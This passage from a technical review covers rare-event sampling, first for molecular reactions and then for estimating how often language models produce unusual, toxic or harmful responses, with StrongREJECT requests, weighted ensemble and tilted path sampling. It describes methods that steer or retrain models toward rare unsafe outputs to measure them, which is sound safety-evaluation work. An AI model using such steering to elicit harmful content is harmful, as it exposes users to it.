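The committor test uses hundreds of runs from each state. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which Peters and Trout proposed in 2006, can use one or two runs from each of thousands of states. It treats each run as the toss of a coin whose unknown bias depends on the starting state, and looks for the formula for that bias that makes the observed outcomes most probable.

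If the formula predicts committor p(x) for state x, and n_B of the runs from x reached B while n_A reached A, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ [n_B ln p(x) + n_A ln(1 − p(x))]

where the sum covers all starting states. Suppose the formula predicts 0.8 for a state with two runs. If both reach B, the state adds 0.45 to the loss. If they split, it adds 1.83, and if both reach A, it adds 3.22. A formula that is confidently wrong therefore does badly.

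Most researchers fit the logit of the committor, q = ln[p/(1−p)], instead of p. The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, about −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −6.9 when p is 0.001. It keeps changing steadily as a state approaches A, where p is too close to zero for its changes to be visible.

Juraszek and Bolhuis applied this method to the Trp-cage paths. The best coordinate they tried combined the helix's deviation from its folded structure with that of the whole protein. This makes sense because the protein's folding routes differ in when the helix forms. But the method only ranks the candidates it is given, so the best one may still omit something important, which the committor test can reveal.

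A neural network can take thousands of candidate coordinates as input at once. *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* (2021) combined such a network with transition path sampling in a method called AIMMD. The program shoots from states on earlier paths, trains the network on the outcomes, and uses the network to choose the next shooting points. It decides when to stop by comparing the number of crossings in recent shots with the number the network predicted.

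Minh and Sarupria object that the method has no definitive check that its result is the true committor, and they recommend adding the histogram test. Matching the total number of crossings is weak evidence, because predictions that are too high for some states and too low for others can still give the right total. Minh and Sarupria also point out that early versions of the method took most of their shots near the halfway point and so had little data elsewhere.

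### A formula for twisting retinal

Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues addressed both criticisms in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026), a study of retinal, the light-absorbing part of many light-sensitive proteins. They simulated retinal in a vacuum, attached to the amino acid lysine. One of its carbon–carbon double bonds can take a bent form (*cis*) or a straighter form (*trans*). Heat alone can twist the bond from one form to the other, but the energy barrier is about 100 kilojoules per mole, or 40 times the typical thermal energy at the simulated temperature.

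The obvious progress coordinate is the angle by which the main chain has twisted about the double bond. It clearly separates the two end states, with A below 20° and B above 160°, but it doesn't capture how the double bond's two carbon atoms also bend out of the plane of their neighbours near the top of the barrier.

The sampling started from a molecule twisted to about 90°, which Töpfer and colleagues assumed to be near the top of the barrier. From each shooting point, the program ran the dynamics forward and backward in time until each end reached A or B, without any force pushing the molecule over the barrier. It spread the shooting points roughly evenly over logits from −20 to +20. Of the 32,727 paths, 9.1% were crossings, which lasted only 0.13 picoseconds on average.

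The network's inputs were the 3,160 distances between pairs of atoms, which build in no assumption about the mechanism. Töpfer and colleagues then trained a second network on 538 inputs that a chemist would recognise, such as bond lengths and angles. To find out which ones mattered, they replaced one input at a time with random values and measured how much the loss rose. The four that stood out were the cosines of the angles that measure the twist around the double bond. There are four such angles because each carbon atom in the bond has two other neighbours.

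The direct measures of out-of-plane bending scored poorly, even though the bending is part of the mechanism. They are zero in *cis*, at the top of the barrier and in *trans*, so they are poor indicators of how far the molecule has progressed. The four twist angles together contain the same information in a more useful form.

**Formula.** A search program then combined the four cosines into formulas of increasing length, a technique called symbolic regression. Here θ₁ is the main-chain angle, and θ₂ is an angle that involves a hydrogen atom. Both go from 0° in *cis* to 180° in *trans*, while θ₃ and θ₄ go the other way. The best formula with two angles was

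q = −5.76 (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)

and the best with all four was

q = (c cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ − cos θ₃)(cos θ₄ + d)

with published values of c = −1.51 and d = 4.63. At least one sign in the second formula must be a misprint. For an untwisted *cis* molecule it gives a logit of about +1.8, or an 86% chance of reaching *trans*, when the logit should be strongly negative. The two-angle formula gives −11.5, as expected.

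The longer formula lowered the loss by only about 8%, but it was the only one that reproduced the order of events. In a typical crossing, the heavy main chain starts to twist, the light hydrogen atom swings across near the top of the barrier, and the main chain then finishes turning. The two-angle formula treats both angles alike and merges these steps into one smooth motion. Töpfer and colleagues conclude that the loss does not reliably show whether a formula captures the mechanism. An investigator needs the longer formula to learn how the crossing happens, but may not need it to estimate the rate.

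Töpfer and colleagues ran the histogram test on 145 structures with a predicted committor near 0.5. The measured committors formed a narrow peak with a mean of 0.506. For a broader test, they measured the committors of 438 structures from an independent run, using 400 outcomes for each. The measured committor was exactly 0 or 1 for 175 of these structures, and those values have no finite logit. For the other 263, the network's predictions agreed well with the measurements, especially for committors between 0.02 and 0.98.

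This evidence is strong in the middle of the range but much weaker near A and B. If none of 400 runs reaches B, the committor is probably below 0.75%, but it could be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁸. The training data have the same limit. With evenly spread shooting points, about 16,000 runs would start at logits between −20 and −10, and the expected number reaching B would be only about 0.07. The network extrapolates its values there from better-sampled states.

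The formula also leaves out velocities, which Töpfer and colleagues averaged over. This works well for ordering structures along the reaction, but near the top of the barrier, the direction in which the atoms are moving can strongly affect the outcome. Two identical structures may therefore have different chances of completing the reaction.

### The second molecule

The explanation for the order of events was that the heavy main chain and the light hydrogen respond at different speeds. Along the path of lowest free energy, both angles twist together rather than in sequence. If the explanation is right, a molecule with a larger difference in mass should show the sequence more clearly.

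Töpfer and colleagues tested this on the negatively charged form of *p*-coumaric acid, which absorbs light in a bacterial protein. It has a heavy ring on one side of the double bond and a hydrogen atom on each of the bond's two carbons. No existing model of its forces was accurate enough, so they first retrained a general machine-learned model on quantum-mechanical calculations for 1,778 structures. They then ran 50,000 two-way shots, of which 7,479 crossed a barrier of about 125 kilojoules per mole. The stepwise motion was more pronounced, as predicted.

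The formula was less successful. The search gave

q = (cos θ₃ − 2.52 cos θ₁ − cos θ₄)/0.30

which captures the main trend but fits the outcomes less closely than the network does. The importance of the inputs also fell off gradually, with no clear gap after the first four, so the neighbouring angles may contribute too. Two molecules that twist about one bond are a small sample, and retinal's compact formula may be a lucky case.

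### The circularity objection

All of these remedies need runs that reach B. If every run fails, the loss is lowest when the predicted committor is zero everywhere, so the fit can't distinguish promising states from hopeless ones. An investigator who can't reach B therefore seems unable to learn the coordinate that would help to reach it.

Töpfer and colleagues used chemical knowledge to get around this circularity for retinal. They knew what both end states looked like and could guess a structure between them. Because the dynamics are reversible, simulating forward and backward in time from that structure produced a complete path. This path didn't have to be realistic, since later sampling replaced it.

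A more general solution is to alternate between improving the coordinate and improving the sample. In *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish*, a first committor estimate sets the positions of the interfaces for transition interface sampling. The resulting paths, weighted by their true probabilities, train a better estimate, which sets new interfaces, and the cycle repeats until the estimate stops changing. This also helps far from the top of the barrier, where single shots almost never succeed. The network no longer depends on those shots, because it can learn how quickly the chances fall off towards A from paths that reach one interface and turn back. HIMS's *Understanding mechanisms of molecular rare events from start to finish* (2026) reports successful tests on a two-dimensional landscape and on a small molecule entering and leaving a larger one in water.

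In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) start with even less, only definitions of the two end states. Their procedure alternates between training a network and running adaptive multilevel splitting, a relative of forward flux sampling that sets its interfaces during the run. They deliberately tested it only on two-dimensional examples and leave chemical reactions to later work.

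These results partly answer the objection. The first coordinate can be poor, because even poor interfaces divide the crossing into stages, and a few paths that reach B are enough to start improving the coordinate. But the first round still has to produce those paths, and it may produce none if the initial coordinate leads almost every trial into a dead end.

The estimate can also converge without any sign of a second route if the early paths all follow the same one, as in transition path sampling. Minh and Sarupria expect interfaces to help with this, and path swapping to help more. For retinal, Töpfer and colleagues found only one route in the direction of rotation they studied, so the problem didn't arise.

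A learned committor is safest to use as a progress coordinate that is fixed before a fresh run starts. The network's errors then make the run less efficient, but they don't bias the estimate as long as paths cross the interfaces in order. If the success probability is read directly from the network, those errors can bias it.

For an agent, an investigator could fit the committor using only forward runs, with inputs such as the tests passed, the time left or the language model's hidden states. An agent cannot be run backward from a half-finished task. The investigator could build a nearly finished project by hand and estimate its committor by measuring how often the agent completes it, but the agent might never produce such a state itself.

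## Transition path sampling on a small language model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied transition path sampling to a model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is unusually hard or easy to read, or unusually probable or improbable. The model is so small that they could also generate millions of completions directly and compare the two methods where events were common enough to count.

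The random walk in section four kept only trajectories that reached B. Here, a score for each completion replaces B, and the walk favours high or low scores without excluding any text. A language model can't run backward, so each move replaces only the end of the text, as in the forward-only version of the shooting move.

### Regenerating a completion from a random cut

A move has three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current completion and delete everything after it.
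2. Let the model write a new ending in the ordinary way.
3. Score the new text and accept or reject it. After a rejection, count the old text again.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes completion x, and φ(x) the score of x. The walk should visit each completion in proportion to a tilted probability:

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

The number λ is the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A tilt of zero gives the model's own distribution, while a negative tilt favours high scores and a positive tilt favours low ones. If one text scores ten points more than another, setting λ = −1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

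The acceptance rule follows from the Metropolis–Hastings formula in section four. Call the part of the text before the cut b, the old ending e and the new ending e′. The old and new texts share b, so the ratio of their tilted probabilities is

[p(e′|b) / p(e|b)] × e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))

The move picks a particular cut with probability 1/L_old, where L is the number of tokens in the completion, and then writes the new ending with probability p(e′|b). The reverse move picks the same cut with probability 1/L_new and writes the old ending with probability p(e|b). The ratio of the reverse move's probability to the forward move's is therefore

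[L_old / L_new] × [p(e|b) / p(e′|b)]

When we multiply the two ratios, the model's probabilities cancel. The acceptance probability is

min[1, (L_old / L_new) × e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))]

Every completion in the experiment has 100 tokens, so the length factor is 1. The factor would matter for an agent, because its attempts differ in length.

In a July 2026 talk, Dorman and colleagues gave an example with the prompt "The sky is" and a tilt towards text that is harder to read. The current text, "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", has a readability score of −3.86. The model rewrites it as "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. The score rises, so the program accepts the change. The model then replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy", which lowers the score to 0.91. The acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a tilt of about −0.1. The program draws a random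 number, 0.94, which is above 0.87, so it rejects the change and counts the "dazzling" sentence a second time.

The model writes every new ending with its usual token probabilities, and the tilt affects only which texts the walk keeps. For a score such as readability, an investigator therefore only needs a way to make the model continue a partial text, not access to its weights or token probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* nevertheless groups the method with those that sample from a biased distribution, because the collected texts are not a sample from the original model until the investigator reweights them.

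### From tilted samples to probabilities

Suppose that in a sample with λ = −1, texts scoring 10 are as common as texts scoring 0. The tilt has made the texts scoring 10 22,000 times more probable relative to those scoring 0, so under the model itself they must be 22,000 times rarer.

A single tilt is rarely enough, just as umbrella sampling of paths needs more than one range. The investigator samples at several tilts, each close enough to the next that the two samples share many scores, and combines them with a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR. It gives each sampled text the weight

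w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [Nₖ e^(−λₖφ(x)) / Z(λₖ)]

where Nₖ is the number of samples taken at tilt λₖ. The weight is the model's probability of writing x divided by the number of times we should expect x in the pooled sample. Both contain p(x), which cancels. Adding up the weights of all sampled texts whose scores lie in some range gives the estimated probability of that range.

The constants Z(λₖ) are unknown at first, but the weights must also satisfy

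Z(λₖ) = Σ w(x) e^(−λₖφ(x))

where the sum covers the whole pooled sample. The program guesses the constants, calculates the weights, uses them to improve the constants, and repeats until both stop changing. Z(0) is 1 by definition, which sets the scale. (At one point the paper prints 1/Nₖ where the standard method has Nₖ, but its own calculation of overlap uses Nₖ.)

MBAR is correct only in the limit of large samples, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble simulation can give an unbiased estimate of a success probability even from a finite number of trajectories.

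### The experiment with TinyStories-8M

TinyStories-8M is a language model with about eight million parameters, trained on simple stories that a larger language model generated. Dorman and colleagues gave it the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" and had it generate 100 more tokens.

The first score was the automated readability index, which they calculated for the prompt and completion together:

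4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The model learned from text for small children, so Dorman and colleagues treat a high index as an example of unwanted behaviour. They capped the index at 15, partly because a few texts with extreme values and high probabilities made the walk reject nearly every change.

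The second score was the logarithm of the completion's probability. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p(x)^(1 − λ), so a negative λ favours probable completions and a positive λ favours improbable ones.

For each score they used ten tilts in each direction, which for readability ran from 0.1 to 1 and from −0.1 to −1. Each walk spent 40,000 moves at the weakest tilt, then continued from its last text at the next one, and so on. This gradual increase, called annealing, lets the walk start each tilt with a text already fairly typical of that tilt. They ran ten such walks in each direction and added 200,000 ordinary completions to the pool.

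| | Direct sampling | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Completions generated for each score | 4.2 million | about 8 million |
| New tokens per completion | 100 | about 50 |
| Total tokens | about 4.2 × 10⁸ | about 4 × 10⁸ |

A path-sampling move takes about half as much compute as a direct sample because a random cut keeps half of the text on average.

Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each walk's moves at every tilt. They then checked whether the ten walks at each tilt agreed, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between the walks' averages with the variation within each walk. It approaches 1 as the walks converge on the same distribution. If walks get stuck on different texts, each one varies little while their averages differ, so the statistic is large. They dropped every tilt with a value of 1.1 or more. They also checked that neighbouring tilts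 overlapped enough for MBAR. Each final estimate used about seven million completions.

### How far the estimates reach

Direct counting gives good estimates in the middle of the range, but its readability histogram ended roughly where the training stories did. The path-sampling histogram continued well beyond them, down to densities of around 10⁻¹⁰. The tails did not follow a normal curve, so fitting one to the common scores would not have predicted them.

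The estimates for log-probability were lower still. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues reported probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about 10⁶ samples, and called this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. With the paper's count of eight million generated completions, the improvement would be a little over 10⁷-fold. Both figures compare the number of completions path sampling used with the number of direct samples needed, on average, to see one such event. A fairer test would compare the work each method needs for the same accuracy.

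To measure the error, Dorman and colleagues resampled their collection 100 times, drawing whole walks at random with replacement, and repeated the entire analysis each time. The spread of the results gave 96% confidence intervals. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling. Resampling whole walks is sensible because successive texts in a walk are correlated, but with only ten walks in each direction, the intervals are rough.

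Dorman and colleagues also compared the final histogram with one made from the first half of the moves at each tilt. Doubling the run length changed most estimates only slightly, but it changed some in the tails by nearly 100% of their final value. They conclude that the tail estimates may still shift substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude. The comparison only partly supports this, because a change of 90% of the final value could mean that the first estimate was nearly twice the final one or only a tenth of it.

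The changes were about as large as the confidence intervals or slightly smaller. This suggests that some of the error comes from walks that have not yet settled, and running more walks of the same length would not remove that error. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend making the walks longer rather than running more of them.

A test on four other prompts, with half as many moves per tilt, gave similar results. Path sampling reached further into the tails than direct sampling in every case except the low-readability tail of one prompt, where a different set of tilts might have worked better.

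Re and colleagues repeated the readability experiment with 6.68 million texts and divided the scores into 80 ranges, 16 of which remained empty. They could measure the variance of the estimate to within 20% in only 38 of the other 64, and the uncertainty grew sharply towards the tails. Both the estimates in the tails and their measured variances are therefore imprecise.

They also reduced the variance by predicting, from an unfinished text, the probability that the finished text would fall in a given range. This probability is the committor for that range. Suppose the prediction is 0.10, and two equally likely next tokens would change it to 0.05 and 0.25. The average prediction after the next token is 0.15, which differs from the first prediction by 0.05. The sum of these differences along a sampled text, plus the prediction for the bare prompt, is an estimate of the probability. With the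 exact committor, every difference would be zero, so a single text would give the exact probability.

Re and colleagues had only approximate predictions, based on the position in the text and the number of characters, words and sentences in it. These cut the variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 900,000 extra completions. The improvement is modest, but the method uses token probabilities the model has already calculated.

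### Repetitive text in the tail

Dorman and colleagues generated another 2.1 million completions with tilts towards high readability scores, to see what the extreme texts were like. Among ordinary completions, those with higher scores were slightly less probable. But they also found a group of texts with scores far above the range of the training stories that the model was quite likely to write compared with other equally extreme texts.

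Many of these were highly repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has "a friend named Trurururu", and the text soon becomes a string of more than 50 repetitions of "ru". The index counts the string as one long word, which raises the number of characters per word. Once repetition has started, continuing it also reduces the text's probability relatively little. For example, if the model gives each further "ru" a probability of 0.9, 50 in a row have a probability of about 0.005, whereas 50 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.2 each would have a combined probability of about 10⁻³⁵.

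High scores therefore did not come mainly from advanced vocabulary or long sentences. An investigator who had only the probability of a score above 14 might have mistaken it for the chance that the model writes like a university textbook. Reading the collected texts prevents this mistake, and Dorman and colleagues use them to propose a filter that limits consecutive repeats and takes little compute.

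The same texts also caused trouble for the sampling. Strongly tilted walks often got stuck in them, because almost any new ending lowered the score. One solution is parallel tempering, the equivalent of path swapping for walks at different tilts. For two walks i and j, the program accepts a swap of their current texts with probability

min[1, e^((λᵢ − λⱼ)(φᵢ − φⱼ))]

A walk trapped at a strong tilt can then receive an ordinary text and start again.

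As with other forward-only moves, the beginning of the sequence rarely changes. In a 100-token sequence, a move replaces the fifth token only about 5% of the time, and the published pseudocode never replaces the first. Keeping the first token fixed hardly matters here, since it only continues the word "rhinoceros", but it would matter for a prompt that allows many different openings.

Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, so the walk could change an early passage and keep the rest. They also suggest writing the new endings with a different model, such as one fine-tuned to produce high scores. In that case the probabilities in the acceptance rule no longer cancel, so the program must calculate how likely each ending is under both models.

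### Why the score has to be graded

Readability suits this method because it varies almost continuously, so a walk can climb from 2 to 3 to 5 by keeping small improvements. Success on a task is usually binary. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the model succeeds once in a billion attempts. All failures have the same score, so the walk accepts every change from one failure to another, whatever the tilt. The tilt therefore doesn't help the walk find its first success, which takes at least a billion moves on average. After that, a tilt strong enough to make success and failure equally common would keep the walk among successes, since it would accept a return to failure only about once in a billion tries.

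Dorman and colleagues therefore advise against tilting directly on a yes-or-no property. For a property that is almost always zero, they recommend a proxy that varies smoothly and correlates well with it. The proxy can be built from expert knowledge or from a reward model, a model trained to grade outputs. For unsafe text, their example is a count of words that suggest the text may be unsafe. They have not yet tried this, and the talk lists a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

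For a programming task, the proxy might be the number of tests passed. If there are ten tests and success means passing them all, a tilt of −1 makes a success 22,000 times more probable relative to an attempt that passes none. More importantly, the walk can reach a success one test at a time. The proxy helps little if several tests pass only together, or if the attempts that pass nine tests use an approach that rules out passing the tenth. A high score can also be far from what the investigator intended, as it was with the repetitive stories.

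Success can be defined separately from the proxy, however. MBAR gives every sampled attempt a weight, and the investigator can estimate the probability of success by adding up the weights of the attempts that actually succeeded, whatever their proxy scores. A poor proxy then makes the estimate less precise without changing the quantity being estimated. But if none of the sampled attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero, however high their proxy scores.

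## Weighted ensemble sampling on language-model responses

Tilted path sampling needs a graded score to steer its random walk towards the event. Weighted ensemble simulation can estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event directly, but it still needs a way to tell which walkers are more likely to reach the event. In October 2026, Zixuan Liu and colleagues applied the method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, to measure how often a model gives an unsafe response to a fixed prompt. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure with a probability of one in a million could happen thousands of times a day.

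### Partial responses as walkers

The walkers are partial responses that all start from the prompt alone. The program pauses them at fixed positions in the response, called checkpoints, and resamples them within bins by a slightly different rule from the one in section three. It divides N new walkers about equally among the occupied bins, drawing them from each bin's current walkers with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each new walker gets an equal share of its bin's total weight. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that count as the event.

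Suppose a bin has five places and holds two walkers, with weights of 0.004 and 0.001. Each place gets a weight of 0.001, and copies of the heavier walker fill four of the places on average. The lighter walker disappears about a third of the time.

This version redraws the walkers in every bin at every checkpoint, whereas ordinary splitting and merging leaves a bin alone if it already holds the right number. The extra redrawing adds some avoidable randomness but no bias.

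### Hidden states first, the event score later

Ideally, each bin would group partial responses with similar committors, but the committor is unknown. The event score, a classifier's rating of the text so far, is the obvious substitute, but it is a poor predictor of how a very short text will continue because it measures how far the text already shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a story that will turn toxic may look much like any other after four tokens.

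Liu and colleagues therefore use the model's hidden states for the early bins. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a token. Earlier research found that hidden states from early in a response can predict properties of the finished response, such as whether it will be safe. K-means, a standard clustering method, groups partial responses with similar hidden states into bins. Unlike the learned committors in section five, this requires no training on outcomes.

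At a later checkpoint, the program switches to bins based on the score. It places 11 boundaries so that half the scores lie above the first, a quarter above the second, and so on, down to one in 2,048 above the last. It also adds fixed boundaries, because the last of the 11 may still be far below the score that defines the event.

Reading the hidden states requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, an investigator could use the score throughout or cluster the texts with a separate embedding model, which Liu and colleagues suggest as future work.

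### The variance formula

For a large number of walkers, the variance of the estimate is approximately σ²/N, where

σ² = U₀ + Σ (π²/α) × (V + U)

and the sum covers every bin at every checkpoint where resampling takes place. The terms are:

- U₀ is the variance of the committor after the first stretch of generation. It doesn't depend on the bins.
- π is the probability that an ordinary response falls in the bin at that checkpoint, and α is the share of the walkers the bin receives. A bin that has much of the probability but few walkers adds a lot of variance.
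- V is the variance of the committor among the responses in the bin. It measures the damage from drawing survivors at random, and it is zero if they all have the same chance of success.
- U is the uncertainty that the next stretch of generation adds. For each response in the bin, it takes the variance of the committor at the next checkpoint, then averages over the bin.

This is the formula from section three with the committor in place of h, as expected for a process with a fixed end. Direct sampling has σ² = p(1−p), so the method improves on direct sampling only if its σ² is less than p(1−p).

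For example, suppose the only checkpoint is halfway through the response. One partial response in 100 has a committor of 0.001, and the rest have a committor of 0, so p is 10⁻⁵. If one bin holds exactly the promising responses and gets half the walkers, then π²/α is 0.0002, V is zero and U is about 0.001. Adding U₀, which is about 10⁻⁸, gives a σ² of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, so each walker is worth about 48 direct samples. If all the partial responses share a single bin, σ² is slightly above 10⁻⁵, so resampling makes the result very slightly worse than direct sampling.

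Bad bins can do much more harm than that. At the first checkpoint, the 11 score boundaries create 12 bins with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the score is uninformative, V + U is the same in every bin. With equal numbers of walkers in each, π²/α sums to about 4, compared with 1 for a single bin. This quadruples the checkpoint's contribution, because the bin with half the probability gets only a twelfth of the walkers. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that doubling the number of bins helps only if it more than halves the sum of π²(V + U).

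The formula assumes that the bins are fixed in advance, but the hybrid method uses k-means to define them from the walkers, so the formula is only approximate here.

### The toxic-story test

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a four-layer relative of the model in section six. In one prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it. The model wrote 20 more tokens, with a checkpoint every four tokens, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Each run had 14,336 walkers, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 random seeds. For reference, they generated 1,048,576 ordinary completions and estimated the probability of a toxic story as 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

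They compared the method with two others that learn to produce the event more often and then reweight the samples to correct for this, as variational path sampling does. Twisted SMC learns functions that guide generation towards the event, and LMTailRisk steers the model's internal activations. Both used 10,240 samples for training and 4,096 for the estimate, the same total budget. In the table, the gain is the number of direct samples equivalent to one walker.

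| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Error of the mean | Runs returning zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, layer 4, average over tokens | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hybrid, layer 3 joined with final layer | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Hybrid, layer 3, latest token | 1.19 | 2.93 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
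| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 10.5% | 12.5% | not given |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 34.7% | 10.9% | not given |

The best hybrid's mean error of 4.2% describes the average of all the runs. The standard deviation between single runs was about 160% of the reference value, compared with about 240% expected for direct sampling with 14,336 completions. To reduce a single run's error to 10%, the hybrid would need about 3.7 million walkers, while direct sampling would need 8.1 million samples.

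The errors of the means are also poor evidence for ranking the methods. The weighted ensemble estimates are unbiased for any choice of bins, so the errors of their means come from chance alone, either in the runs or in the reference. The reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%. The mean of 40 hybrid runs is uncertain by about 25%, and the mean of 40 score-only runs by about 60%. Errors of 1.0%, 4.2% and 10.5% are therefore indistinguishable, and even an error of 49.7% could easily be due to chance.

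The spread between runs is better evidence, and it favours the hybrids over the score alone. Calculated in the same way as the other gains, the gain is about 0.5 for Twisted SMC and 0.6 for LMTailRisk, so both did worse than direct sampling with the full budget. If an investigator could reuse the trained generator for many estimates and leave training out of the budget, the gains would be about 1.6 and 2.2, close to the hybrid's.

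These gains are rough estimates, because a few unusually high results largely determine the standard deviation. The published rates of zero estimates for the weighted ensemble also correspond to 34 runs rather than 40. Out of 34 runs, the best hybrid returned zero once, the score-only version twice, and random bins 31 times (91.2%). Random bins were therefore no better than direct sampling, since 14,336 direct samples would contain no toxic story about 84% of the time.

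Rarely returning zero is an advantage when the investigator can do only one run, because a direct run of this size gives either zero or at least 7 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the reference. The score-only version also rarely returned zero, but its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would.

With score-only bins, 97.3% of the final stories were toxic, compared with 76.7% for the best hybrid. A high share does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because thousands of toxic stories may descend from a few early walkers. The published effective sample size is meant to measure how many weighted samples contribute to the estimate, but it does not account for this shared ancestry. It was about 750 for most versions, which would suggest an error of about 4%, and was highest for the random bins, at 4,085.

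Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each checkpoint added to the variance. As in Borrero and Escobedo's method, they estimated each walker's committor from its descendants. They divided the final weight of the successful descendants by the walker's own weight. The hybrids had lower contributions than the score-only version at most checkpoints. The plot shows contributions of zero for random bins, which would normally be ideal, but most of those runs had no successes and therefore no variation to measure, so this check alone could make a failed run look ideal.

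These results also don't establish how much the hidden states helped. The hybrids in the table switched to the score at the eighth token, so hidden states set the bins at no more than two of the four resampling steps. The main comparison has no version that skips resampling until the switch, so some of the improvement over the score-only version may come from not using the score too early.

### Harmful requests to larger models

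The second test used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each method had a budget of 1,024 responses and was run five times, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. The hybrid used the final layer's hidden states, averaged over all generated tokens, because this choice had been fairly reliable for the stories. The table shows the results for Llama in three of the benchmark's six categories.

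| Category | Reference probability | Hybrid estimate | Hybrid error | Score-only error | Twisted SMC error | LMTailRisk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 13.9% | 31.7% | 54.4% | 30.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 15.8% | 45.6% | 79.3% | 43.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 25.6% | 61.2% | 100% | 128.8% |

The hybrid had the smallest error in each category, but the first two events are common enough to estimate by direct sampling. With 1,024 direct samples, the standard deviation would be about 0.50 percentage points for disinformation and 0.60 for hate and harassment. If the ranges in the table are standard deviations between runs, as in the story test, the hybrid did no better than direct sampling in these two categories. In the disinformation category, it also raised the share of harmful responses only slightly,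 from 2.59% in ordinary sampling to 2.90% of its final responses.

For illegal goods, direct sampling would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, more than twice the hybrid's. This fits the expectation that the method helps more with rarer events, although five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably.

### Changing the event after the run

A weighted ensemble run produces a weighted sample of all the model's responses, including failures. An investigator who later changes the definition of the event can rescore the stored responses and add up the weights of those that meet the new definition. The new estimate is also unbiased, because the old definition affected only the bins.

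Liu and colleagues tested this with the rhinoceros prompt from section six. They set the toxicity threshold at 5, then lowered it to 3 without generating anything new. The reference probability rose from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The hybrid with layer 4 averages gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ and the score-only version 3.30 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted SMC gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and LMTailRisk 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, both less than half the reference. About 300 direct samples met the wider definition, so sampling error in the reference can't explain gaps that large.

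The learned generators fail here because they have learned to avoid responses outside the original event. Let ρ be the share of the new event's probability that the old definition left out, and η the probability that the generator produces one of those added responses. With N samples, the relative variance is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

In this test ρ is about 0.85. An estimate from 4,096 samples would have an error of at least 42% if η were 0.001, and at least 420% if η were 10⁻⁵. In the second case, most estimates would be too low because their samples would include none of the added responses. A perfect generator for the original event would never produce the added responses.

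Lowering a threshold is fairly easy, because bins that separate high scores from low ones are still useful. For an event unrelated to the original score, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the bins might make it less precise than direct sampling. An agent evaluator could use the same approach to correct a grading error after an expensive set of runs, if the stored record contains what the corrected grader needs.

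### Learned generators and multilevel splitting

A learned generator can achieve far larger gains when the event is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's parameters until the event becomes common, then reweights the responses. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. The method needs no successful examples to start from, but it needs a smooth substitute for the event to guide training. The gain isn't directly comparable with Liu's 2.16, since direct sampling performs much worse at 10⁻⁹ than at 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues also warn that small changes to token probabilities multiply over a long response. If the altered model made each of 10,000 tokens just 1% less probable,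 the response's weight would be about 10⁴³. Weighted ensemble simulation avoids this problem because it never alters the model.

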